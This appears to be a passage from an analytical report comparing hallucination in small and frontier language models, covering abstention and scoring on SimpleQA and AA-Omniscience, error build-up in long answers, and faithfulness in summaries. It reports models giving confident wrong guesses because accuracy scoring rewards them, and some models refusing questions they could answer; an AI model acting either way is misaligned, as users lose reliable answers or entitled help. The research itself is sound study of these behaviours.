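Small models store fewer facts than large ones, so they more often get questions they don't know the answer to. A model can then abstain or produce a plausible guess. In this section, a hallucination is a confident guess that turns out to be false. Whether a model abstains or guesses depends on how its developer trained it as well as on what it knows, so its knowledge and its tendency to abstain need to be measured separately.

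### Two ways to count wrong answers

Suppose a model answers c questions correctly, p partly correctly and i incorrectly, and abstains on a. Developers and researchers report two different rates, often under the same name:

error rate = i / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The error rate is the share of all questions that the model gets wrong. The hallucination rate leaves out the questions it gets right, so it measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. A model can lower its error rate by knowing more or guessing less, but its hallucination rate falls mainly when it guesses less.

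OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions described earlier. The first three rows are OpenAI's figures, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Share of questions (%) | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong (error rate) | 26 | 75 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Hallucination rate | 33 | 99 |
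| Right when the model answers | 46 | 24 |

The two models, o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini, answer about the same share of questions correctly. The older o4-mini attempts nearly every question and gets three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini declines to answer about half. OpenAI chose an example that makes its newer model look good, and it doesn't disclose the size of either model. Even so, the comparison shows that a model can guess much less often and still get almost as many answers right.

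### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first. If a user asks for a stranger's birthday, a model that guesses a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over 1,000 such questions, it will get two or three right and about 997 wrong. A model that always admits ignorance will get none right and none wrong, so it will rank below the guesser on accuracy.

The general rule takes one line of algebra. Say a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs k points. A model with probability q of being right gains q - k(1 - q) on average by answering, which is positive when

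q > k / (1 + k)

Accuracy scoring has no penalty for wrong answers (k = 0), so any chance of being right justifies an answer. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses half a point, the threshold falls to one third.

OpenAI argues that most leaderboards and benchmarks set k to zero and that developers who compete on them end up with models that guess. It doubts that a few dedicated hallucination tests can outweigh hundreds of tests scored by accuracy, and wants the main benchmarks to change their scoring.

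Scoring explains why models keep guessing, but the ability to guess comes from pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Spelling errors disappear as models grow because spelling follows consistent patterns. Birthdays don't, and the text doesn't label statements as true or false, but a model that has learned what birthdays look like can still produce one for anybody.

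OpenAI also argues that small models can avoid hallucinating. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned some has to estimate whether it can answer correctly. This is a good argument that small models can admit ignorance, but it uses the easiest case. Much of what users ask is about things a small model has only partly learned, like the third tier of Li's recall test, where Qwen3.5 9B got 68% of the questions right. On such questions, a small model has to make the same estimate as a large one.

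### Training a model to abstain

Developers teach abstention in post-training, the stages after pretraining that turn a text predictor into an assistant. This is difficult because "I don't know" is a good reply only to questions that the particular model would get wrong. Developers first have to find out which ones those are.

Microsoft's Phi-4 technical report (2024) describes one way to train a model to admit ignorance. The researchers asked the model the same trivia questions repeatedly, then trained it to give the correct answer to those it usually got right and to refuse those it usually got wrong. They also made up unanswerable questions and paired them with refusals. A later stage used pairs of replies to teach the model to prefer a correct answer to a refusal, and a refusal to a wrong answer.

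Before post-training, Phi-4 answered about 7% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 90% incorrectly, and declined the other 3%. Afterwards it answered 3% correctly and 16% incorrectly, and declined 81%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, fell from about 97% to 16%. Microsoft's researchers considered the new behaviour better even though the model's SimpleQA score fell.

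Those refusals were partly selective. If Phi-4 had declined questions at random, the share of its answers that were right would have stayed at 7%, but it rose to about 16%. That still leaves about five wrong answers for every right one. The training made Phi-4 answer far less often, but it did not make the model reliably decline the questions it would get wrong.

OpenAI's model card for its two open-weight gpt-oss models (2025) reports "hallucination rates" on SimpleQA of 91% for the 20-billion-parameter model and 78% for the 120-billion one, but these are error rates by the definitions above. The smaller model answered about 7% of the questions correctly and the larger about 17%. Their hallucination rates in the second sense are 98% and 94%, so both almost always guess instead of abstaining. Roughly ten of the 13 points between their error rates come from the larger model knowing more.

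Phi-4 gave wrong answers to 16% of the questions, compared with 91% for gpt-oss-20B. Size and release date can't explain the difference, because Phi-4 is smaller and came out eight months earlier.

### A test that penalises wrong answers

SimpleQA cannot be used to compare many small models, because few of their developers publish all three shares. The best source for a like-for-like comparison is AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025).

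An automated system running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed any that were ambiguous or depended on a particular document. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8. A reply of 25 counts as partly correct, and a reply that the model would need to check a table counts as an abstention. Gemini 2.5 Flash grades the replies.

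The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. This makes high hallucination rates harder to excuse than on a test without such a statement. But the prompt does not give the size of the penalty for a wrong answer, so a model cannot work out how sure it should be before answering.

The main score, the Omniscience Index, sets the penalty k at 1:

index = 100 · (c - i) / (c + p + i + a)

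It runs from -100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. Accuracy A and hallucination rate H, both written as fractions, are enough to calculate it:

index = 100 · [A - H(1 - A)]

When the test launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above 0, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. A model that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty. None of the 36 models came close to declining every question. The most cautious attempted 42% of them, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

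Among the open-weight models, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Parameter count alone was a poor predictor of a model's score on the index. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, for example, scored higher than models of similar size and some larger ones. Release date was also a poor predictor, as Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, scored higher than the much newer Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast.

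### Small and frontier models in 2026

The next table uses results from the first version of the test. The small Qwen figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026), the Gemma figures from its *Gemma 4* (2026), and the Qwen3.5 27B score from its *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) published the scores for MiniCPM5-2B and gpt-oss-20B in September. The 2026 frontier scores come from a September copy of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, and the 2025 frontier scores come from Jackson and colleagues. A tilde marks a value calculated from the other two columns, and a dash marks a missing value.

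| Model | Total parameters | Right (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B 2507 (2025) | 4B | 12.7 | 84 | -61 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4B | 12.8 | 80 | -57 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9B | 14.7 | 82 | -56 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5.1B | – | – | -24 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8B | – | – | -20 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 2B | 8 | 22 | -12 |
| Single-GPU: gpt-oss-20B, high effort (2025) | 20B | – | – | -63 |
| Single-GPU: Gemma 4 26B | 27B | – | – | -48 |
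| Single-GPU: Gemma 4 31B | 31B | – | – | -45 |
| Single-GPU: Qwen3.5 27B | 27B | – | – | -42 |
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | undisclosed | 39 | 81 | ~-10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | undisclosed | 16 | 26 | ~-6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | undisclosed | 36 | ~49 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | undisclosed | 67 | ~73 | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | undisclosed | – | – | 44 |

No Phi model appears in these comparisons, so Phi-4's SimpleQA results remain the nearest evidence for that family.

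Among the Gemma 4 models, which Google released together, the two smallest score far better than the two largest. E4B scores 25 points higher than the 31B model, although the larger model almost certainly answers more questions correctly. The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the 31B model's share of wrong answers must be at least 25 percentage points higher than E4B's. Artificial Analysis reports the reversal without explaining it, but the most likely cause is a difference in post-training.

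In the Qwen3.5 family, the index rises with size, from -57 at 4 billion parameters to -42 at 27 billion and -30 at 397 billion. The hallucination rate is no lower for the 9B model (82%) than for the 4B (80%).

Qwen models improved only slightly on this index between generations. The 4B model scored four points higher than its 2025 predecessor, nearly all from fewer wrong guesses. But the score for the same Qwen3.5 9B model changed from -56 in March to -53 in September, so part of the four-point gain may come from changes in how Artificial Analysis ran the test. Over the same generation, the 4B model rose from 18 to 27 on the company's general Intelligence Index.

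MiniCPM5-2B, from a Chinese family of very small models, gets its high score by attempting only 29% of the questions. The 1-billion-parameter model in the same family had a hallucination rate of 1%, the lowest of any model on the September leaderboard. It admits ignorance more consistently than any frontier model on that list, but there are also far more questions it can't answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) notes that other models below 2 billion parameters tend to attempt many questions and get a high share wrong.

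Claude Fable 5.1 has a lower error rate than Qwen3.5 9B, 24% against 70%, because it answers correctly far more often. On the questions it does not get right, it still gives a wrong answer a calculated 73% of the time, only nine points below the Qwen model.

A newer group of frontier models does often decline to answer instead of guessing. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with an index of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Those values imply that it gets about 59% of questions right and under 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 gets more right, 68%, but about 22% wrong. These results can't be compared with the table because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy in October 2026, which lowered most scores.

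There is little sign that developers have inflated their scores by training on the tenth of the questions that Artificial Analysis has made public. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions correlate at 0.991 and differ by 0.2 points on average.

### Earlier evidence that larger models were worse

For several years, larger models looked less reliable in published research. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions for *TruthfulQA* that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. GPT-J with 6 billion parameters was 17% less truthful than a version with 125 million.

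Larger models scored worse on TruthfulQA partly because they had learned popular falsehoods more thoroughly, along with everything else people write. The scoring also counts a reply with no content, such as "I have no comment", as truthful. Small models of that period gave more of these replies, which raised their truthfulness scores without making them useful.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024) compared models from the GPT, Llama and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and transforming information. Early models often avoided questions. Larger models that had also been trained to follow instructions avoided fewer and gave plausible wrong answers much more often, including some that human checkers overlooked.

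In that paper, "avoided" covers replies that strayed from the question as well as plain admissions of ignorance, so some of the avoidance that disappeared was just incoherence. But the rise in plausible wrong answers is a real drawback, and it fits OpenAI's account, since developers trained those models to be helpful and then judged them by accuracy.

Results from later models show that this came from how models were trained at the time. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstains on half of the SimpleQA questions, while its predecessor almost never abstained. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the current AA-Omniscience leaderboard, at 4%. Larger models in the Gemma 4 family still guess more than smaller ones, as Zhou and colleagues found in the models they studied, but this pattern now holds only for particular families.

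### What abstention costs

A model that abstains often is less useful to someone who wants an answer, even a doubtful one. How much less depends on the price of a mistake. On the September figures, MiniCPM5-2B gets 8% right and 20% wrong, while Qwen3.5 9B gets 16% right and 69% wrong. If a wrong answer costs k times what a right one is worth, the Qwen model is the better choice only when

16 - 69k > 8 - 20k

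which means k below about 0.16. Someone brainstorming pub-quiz answers may well be in that position. Anyone looking up a drug dose or a filing deadline is not, and both models are poor choices for that person anyway.

The choice is closer for frontier models. The same calculation for Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon gives a break-even value of about 0.54, so a user who minds a wrong answer half as much as they value a right one has little reason to prefer either. Despite its 4%, Argon is not among the top three on the index. With so few wrong answers, it must therefore get fewer than half of the questions right.

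Models sometimes refuse questions that they could have answered from memory. Phi-4 lost more than half of its few correct answers in post-training. In Li's recall test, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused many questions that it could answer with its thinking mode on. A high abstention rate can therefore mean that a model refuses questions it would get wrong, or that it refuses too many it could answer. Telling these apart requires measuring how well the model separates the two kinds of question. Summarisation tests report answer rates for a similar reason.

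Abstaining also doesn't help with errors the model has no reason to suspect. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. Across 2,925 questions, eight model configurations chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37% of the time when offered only the two names. Many of these errors occurred even though the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. The study didn't compare small models with frontier models, but training like Phi-4's would miss such cases because it sorts questions by whether the model knows the fact.

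Admitting ignorance is much less of a drawback if the model can pass the question on. A laptop assistant that detects when it can't answer reliably can run a search or call a larger model instead of guessing. Jackson and colleagues recommend models with low accuracy and low hallucination rates, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, for this kind of work. A small model that abstains when it should may therefore be more useful inside a larger system than its accuracy suggests.

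### Size, date or training policy

Claude 4.5 Haiku knows about as much as Qwen3.5 9B, answering 16% of questions correctly against 14.7%, but its index is 50 points higher. Nearly all of that gap comes from how often the models guess. If Qwen3.5 9B kept its knowledge but guessed as rarely as Haiku, the index formula would give it about -7 instead of -56.

By contrast, almost all of the gap between Qwen3.5 9B and Claude Fable 5.1 comes from knowledge, which depends heavily on model size. If Qwen kept its own knowledge but had Fable's hallucination rate, it would score about -48, a gain of only eight points. If it had Fable's knowledge but kept its own hallucination rate, it would score about 40, just short of Fable's 43.

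This helps reconcile two positions Artificial Analysis has taken. Its 2025 paper concludes that parameter count does not predict the index well. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis attributed the low scores of Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B partly to their size, since both trailed GPT-5 by more than 30 points despite matching it on general intelligence. GPT-5 guesses about as often as the small Qwen models, so its lead probably comes from greater knowledge. Size predicts the index only when models guess equally often.

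Frontier models also reflect their developers' choices. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates and the high positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed xAI's Grok 4.20 as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%, compared with 64% for Grok 4 at the test's launch. It listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%.

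Small models as a class have not become steadily better at admitting ignorance. The hallucination rate of Qwen's 4B model fell by four points in a generation, but gpt-oss-20B guessed far more than the older Phi-4. Whether a small model admits ignorance depends more on whether its developer chose to train for it than on its release date.

Small models, then, have no fixed gap to close on the hallucination rate, but they do trail on the combined index, where the gap has widened for the Qwen models. Qwen3 4B was 66 points below the best model of November 2025, and Qwen3.5 9B was 97 points below the best model of September 2026. The gap in September 2026 was smaller for MiniCPM5-2B, at 56 points, mostly because it declined to answer. None of the small models in the table had reached 0, the score of a model that never answers.

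## Errors that build up in long answers

Each question in the tests described so far covers one fact. Someone who asks for a biography gets dozens of claims in one reply, usually with no sign of which ones are guesses. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of being true, an answer with 20 claims would be entirely true only about 36% of the time. Real claims are not independent, because errors tend to cluster and become more common towards the end of an answer. In this section, a hallucination is a claim for which a checker finds no support.

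### Checking an answer claim by claim

FActScore, a test from 2023, established the usual procedure. A model writes a person's biography, and a second model splits the text into short statements with one piece of information each. "Harrison Ford is an American actor, born on July 13, 1942" becomes separate claims about his nationality, profession and date of birth. The checker then compares each claim with the person's Wikipedia page. The score is called factual precision:

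precision = supported claims / all claims

Checking claims against a single page causes mistakes. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly named the director of one of his films. FActScore counted the claim as unsupported because the director appears on the film's page but not on Flaherty's. LongFact, a set of prompts on many subjects, comes with a checker called SAFE that instead runs Google searches for each claim. WildHallucinations asks about people and things that users mentioned in real chatbot conversations, and checks the answers against web pages collected for each one.

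Zhao and colleagues had three people with full internet access check 786 claims. The checker FActScore agreed with the majority verdict 70% of the time, and SAFE agreed 84% of the time. Their own checker, which tries Wikipedia first and then Google, agreed 89% of the time. Differences of a few points between studies that use different checkers therefore mean little.

An unsupported claim also isn't always false. *LLMPEDIA*, a 2026 project that publishes encyclopedia articles written from language models' memory, checked about 20,000 claims. It found that on more obscure subjects, the share verified as true fell from 94% to 56%, but the share shown to be false stayed under 2%. The rest could not be confirmed or refuted. If models put well-known facts first and obscure ones later, some of the apparent decline within an answer may come from the checker finding less evidence.

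### Why later claims are worse

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own mistakes. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. It wrongly answered no, then claimed that 13 × 745 makes 9677, when it makes 9685. Asked separately, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor. Zhang and colleagues called this build-up of errors snowballing. Across 1,500 yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 identified 87% of the false claims it had made to justify wrong answers, and the older ChatGPT identified 67%.

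These questions are unusually likely to cause snowballing because the models nearly always answered yes or no in the first word, before working through the problem. Zhao and colleagues found almost no snowballing in biographies. They had GPT-4o continue biographies from an opening sentence that was either its own or altered to contain an error, such as a wrong date of birth. The share of later claims that were supported was 90.8% after the original opening and 91.2% after the altered one.

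GPT-4o's precision fell from 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5% in biographies of about 500. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model running out of the facts it recalls most reliably. Precision dropped more when GPT-4o kept writing about one subject than when it moved between several.

A small model should run out of reliable facts sooner, since it recalls much less in closed-book tests. But Zhao and colleagues' result doesn't rule out snowballing in small models. They tested only GPT-4o, and a wrong date of birth constrains the rest of a biography less than a wrong profession would.

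### Whether larger models decay faster

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that snowballing gets worse with model size, and opens with the claim that "bigger language models are less reliable". He ran eleven open-weight models from Alibaba, Meta and the research institute Ai2, without thinking, on 64 FActScore biographies, 401 prompts from LongFact++ (an extended version of LongFact), and 48 WildHallucinations subjects. Claude split the answers into claims and checked them, using web search for FActScore and LongFact++ and the saved pages for WildHallucinations.

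He then fitted a curve for how the chance p that a claim is unsupported changes with its position in the answer, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end:

ln[p / (1 - p)] = a + b · position + u

The slope b shows how fast errors build up, and u adjusts for some answers being worse throughout. Chakrabarti measures decay as the relative rise, [p(1) - p(0)] / p(0). In the table, the first three columns give the percentage of supported claims in whole answers. The others give the percentage of unsupported claims at the start and end of LongFact++ answers, and the relative rise between them. The end values are calculated from the start values and the relative rise.

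| Model | FActScore | LongFact++ | WildHallucinations | Errors at start | Relative rise (%) | Errors at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 8.7 | 37.1 | 16.5 | 63.0 | 13.9 | 72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 13.4 | 51.7 | 27.4 | 38.3 | 48.5 | 57 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.1 | 59.3 | 33.1 | 26.5 | 86.6 | 49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.5 | 65.0 | 35.8 | 21.2 | 96.6 | 42 |
| Qwen3 14B | 67.2 | 68.7 | 42.3 | 18.7 | 82.1 | 34 |
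| Single-GPU: Qwen3 32B | 65.1 | 75.2 | 37.1 | 11.1 | 152.8 | 28 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 43.2 | 58.7 | 28.4 | 31.9 | 39.7 | 45 |
| Single-GPU: OLMo 3.1 32B | 57.8 | 73.0 | 39.9 | 13.7 | 136.7 | 32 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30.9 | 44.5 | 21.1 | 50.9 | 25.7 | 64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.6 | 53.4 | 29.6 | 34.5 | 60.0 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 61.2 | 37.7 | 25.5 | 79.5 | 46 |

On LongFact++, Qwen3 32B's error rate has the largest relative rise from the start of an answer to the end, but it is still lower at the end than Qwen3 1.7B's is at the start. In all three model families, each larger model has a lower error rate at both the start and the end, so a user who reads the whole answer is better off with the larger model.

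The relative rise in error rate exaggerates the decay of accurate models because it divides by their low starting error rate. Chakrabarti's most dramatic figure, a 39-fold increase in decay, compares Qwen3 1.7B with Qwen3 32B on FActScore. The smaller model starts with 90.1% of its claims unsupported, so its relative rise could be at most 11%, even if every later claim were unsupported. In percentage points, decay is about six times as large in the 32B model, at 32 points compared with 5.

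In reply to such objections, Chakrabarti says that the slope b is statistically significant in nearly every case. That shows errors become more common as an answer goes on, but not that larger models decay faster. On LongFact++, the slope rises from 0.40 for Qwen3 0.6B to 1.00 for the 4B model, then stays between 0.81 and 1.14 for the larger ones. If Qwen3 32B had the 4B model's slope, its lower starting point alone would increase the relative rise from 87% to about 128%, well over half the way to the reported 153%.

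The other two tests give his argument more support. On WildHallucinations, the share of unsupported claims rises from 45% at the start of an answer to about 85% at the end for Qwen3 32B, and from 89% to about 92% for the 0.6B model. The larger model's lead shrinks from 44 points to under seven. On FActScore, Qwen3 32B starts slightly ahead of the 14B model but ends behind it, with about 46% of claims unsupported compared with 36%, though the margins of error are wide. So a larger model can lose most of its advantage by the end of an answer about an obscure subject, but it's hard to say how often this happens from only 64 biographies and 48 subjects.

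### What happens after a false claim

Chakrabarti also compared how often unsupported claims follow other unsupported claims with how often they follow supported ones. The figures below cover only LongFact++ answers that contain both kinds of claim, which leaves out subjects the model knows nothing about.

| Model | Next claim unsupported after a supported one (%) | After an unsupported one (%) | Ratio |
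|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 74 | 80 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 48 | 68 | 1.40 |
| Qwen3 4B | 39 | 60 | 1.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 29 | 50 | 1.71 |

The ratio rises with model size, which Chakrabarti interprets as stronger snowballing. But in each of the three larger models, an error raises the chance of another by 20 or 21 percentage points. The ratio rises across these models only because the larger ones make fewer errors after a supported claim. Even right after an error, the 8B model is more likely to get the next claim right than the 0.6B model is after a supported claim.

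Errors can also cluster without causing one another. A model that has accurate information about an actor's films but not his childhood will make several mistakes in a row when it reaches the childhood. To test for causation, Chakrabarti changed how six models selected words as they generated answers. A larger model from the same family also scored the possible next tokens. Where the two models' scores differed sharply, the method narrowed the spread of the differences across those tokens while keeping their average the same. This cut the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74%. For Qwen3 8B, the rate fell from 34.6% to 12.8%. Widening the spread instead did not help the Qwen and OLMo models, which is some evidence that the narrowing itself mattered.

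Chakrabarti calls these results an upper bound, since the method needs a better model and he picked each model's best setting after seeing the results. Four of the six models also had only about 20 answers each.

A narrower version of the experiment changed only the words between two consecutive unsupported claims and prevented 21 to 60% of the second errors. This version is less convincing because it included only cases where the second claim had already turned out unsupported, so any change could only help. For Qwen3 8B, the method prevented 33 to 39% of second errors. But in the table above, the same model follows an unsupported claim with a supported one half the time without any help, so simply generating a new continuation might have worked as well.

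### Models of the same size from different years

Three of the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, which allows a rough comparison across release dates. For Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024, 76.2% of claims are supported on FActScore, 61.2% on LongFact++ and 37.7% on WildHallucinations. Qwen3 8B, from 2025, scores almost four points higher on LongFact++, but two points lower on WildHallucinations and nearly 29 points lower on FActScore. OLMo 3 7B, also from 2025, scores lower than Llama on all three.

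The newer models therefore show no consistent gain, but the evidence for a flat trend is weak. Each developer chose its own training data, and a model trained more on mathematics and code may recall fewer biographical facts. Llama 3.1 8B scores higher than Qwen3 32B on FActScore, so the model family can matter more than a fourfold difference in size. On Li's test of short-answer recall, however, Qwen3 8B scores three points higher than Llama 3.1 8B.

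Answer length matters too, because a model can score higher on precision by stopping before it runs out of facts. Chakrabarti limited length in at least some of his runs, with a cap of 512 tokens on WildHallucinations. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because models can still fit different numbers of claims into the same space. About 12% of Qwen3 8B's biographies contained no checkable claims. Switching off thinking may also affect the model families differently. Measuring a trend at a fixed model size would require successive generations from one developer, but Chakrabarti's models include only one Qwen generation. They also include no closed frontier model.

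### How far ahead frontier models are

The closest comparison on the same kind of task is with GPT-4o. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, its August 2024 version, released within weeks of Llama 3.1 8B, had a precision of 90.5 to 94.5% on FActScore biographies. That is 14 to 18 points above the Llama model's 76.2%. The two studies used different checkers and different selections of names, so this is only a rough estimate of the gap in mid-2024.

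A larger difference appears on LongFact. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI figure of around 1% for the GPT-5 family's hallucination rate without web search. In Chakrabarti's LongFact++ results, about 31% of the claims made by Qwen3 14B, the most accurate small model, are unsupported. The prompts and checkers differ here too, so these figures do not establish a 30-point gap.

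Fan and colleagues consider LongFact too easy for frontier models, so they wrote 950 harder questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation has three turns, and the model has to cite sources for its claims. Outside programming, the checker samples five claims from each answer and reads the cited sources in full. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. For programming, one invented package or function makes the whole answer count as a hallucination.

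By this stricter standard, cheaper models do worse. Without web search, the average rate is 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. It is 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. The developers of these models don't disclose their sizes, and the open-weight models in the study, such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.7, are far above the size limit for small models. The results support the general link between stronger models and fewer errors in long answers, but they don't measure the gap for a 9-billion-parameter model.

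Errors also carry over between answers. In the three subjects that require citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns, and between 3 and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared. In programming, the rate fell, probably because follow-up questions were narrower. Web search reduced hallucinations much more than moving up a model size did, and it halved Opus 4.5's rate to 30.2%.

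### Long answers in other languages

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, tested eleven open-weight models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters, most of them from 2024, in 30 languages. They trained a detector to mark hallucinated words in answers to about 51,000 questions based on Wikipedia articles. Because the detector makes mistakes, they corrected its counts:

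hallucination rate = (detector precision · marked tokens) / (detector recall · all tokens)

A detector's precision is the share of the tokens it marks that are hallucinated, and its recall is the share of hallucinated tokens that it marks. Hallucination rates corrected for both average between 7 and 12% of tokens, depending on the model. Chakrabarti's figures are much higher, but they are measured per claim, and one wrong year makes a whole claim false while taking up only a few tokens.

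The rates were no higher in languages with little text online. Sindhi had the lowest rate, at 5.8%, and Hebrew the highest, at 16.8%. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) used FActScore biographies in 19 languages and did find differences between languages with more and less data. Part of the disagreement may come from how Obaid ul Islam and colleagues chose their questions. They took them from longer, well-edited articles in each language, which favours subjects that people have written about in that language.

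*HalluScore* (2026) tested frontier and other models on short Arabic answers. GPT-5 gave false information in 25% of cases, and some other models did so in more than 80%. Among the models with low rates of false information, those that wrote replies of 20 to 25 words mixed true and false statements more often than those that wrote about eight.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that size also helps small models in other languages. Across all the models they tested, those with 7 to 9 billion parameters hallucinated significantly less than those with 3 billion or fewer, although in the Gemma 2 family the larger model did slightly worse than the smaller one. The larger models' advantage was greatest in long answers, the opposite of what a user would expect from Chakrabarti's headline.

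## Staying faithful to a supplied document

In much everyday work, someone pastes in a contract or a news article and asks for a summary, or a program searches a company's files and passes the results to the model. The facts are in the supplied text, so stored knowledge matters much less than in a closed-book test, and a small model has a better chance of keeping up. In this section, a hallucination is a statement that the supplied document does not support.

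These errors can be hard to spot. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a news report about an explosion at a Chinese chemical plant. The report called the plant's product "reportedly carcinogenic" and said that the project had been moved away from Xiamen, where the authorities had first planned to build it, because of protests. A summary by xAI's Grok-3 made two natural-sounding claims that the report doesn't support, that the product was carcinogenic and that the plant itself had relocated from Xiamen.

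### How Vectara scores summaries

Vectara, a company that sells document-search software to businesses, has ranked models on this task since 2023. For its *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2025), the company asked each model to summarise 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles, using only the text provided. The scores cover the 831 documents that every model summarised. The median document length is about 217 words.

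A detector called HHEM then compares each summary with its source and gives it a score between 0 and 1. Summaries below 0.5 count as hallucinated. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* describes the detector as a pure classifier, which makes it faster than asking a chatbot for a verdict. The main score is

hallucination rate = flagged summaries / summaries written

Vectara's hallucination rate differs from the one on AA-Omniscience, which leaves out correct answers. A summary counts as one hallucination whether it contains one unsupported detail or several. Vectara also publishes the average length of the summaries and the answer rate, which is the share of documents that the model summarised.

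### Small models on short documents

The next table tracks small models through August 2025, the last edition that used these documents and included most of the main model families. The frontier model in each row is the one with the lowest hallucination rate among those available at the time.

| Date | Small model | Rate (%) | Frontier model | Rate (%) | Point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 7B | 11.3 | GPT-4 | 1.8 | 9.5 |
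| February 2024 | Gemma 1 7B | 14.8 | GPT-4 | 1.8 | 13.0 |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 8B | 7.4 | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| June 2024 | Gemma 2 9B | 10.1 | GPT-4o | 1.5 | 8.6 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4 | GPT-4o | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5 7B | 2.8 | o1-mini | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| December 2024 | Phi-4, 15B | 4.7 | Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| March 2025 | Gemma 3 12B | 2.8 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7 | 2.1 |
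| April 2025 | Qwen3 14B | 2.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The gap between small and frontier models in staying faithful to a supplied document shrank from 9.5 points to 1.5 in under two years, while the gap in factual recall held steady or grew. On 831 documents, Qwen3 14B's rate would mean about 18 flagged summaries, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's about six.

The smallest models improved most. The rate fell from 25.2% for Qwen2.5 0.5B to 3.7% for its successor, Qwen3 0.6B. It also fell from 15.8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 4.4% for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, but at 7 to 8 billion parameters it barely changed, from 2.8% to 3.0%. The rate for Google's 2-billion-parameter model fell from 27.8% in Gemma 1.1 to 7.0% in Gemma 2, and the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 reached 5.3%.

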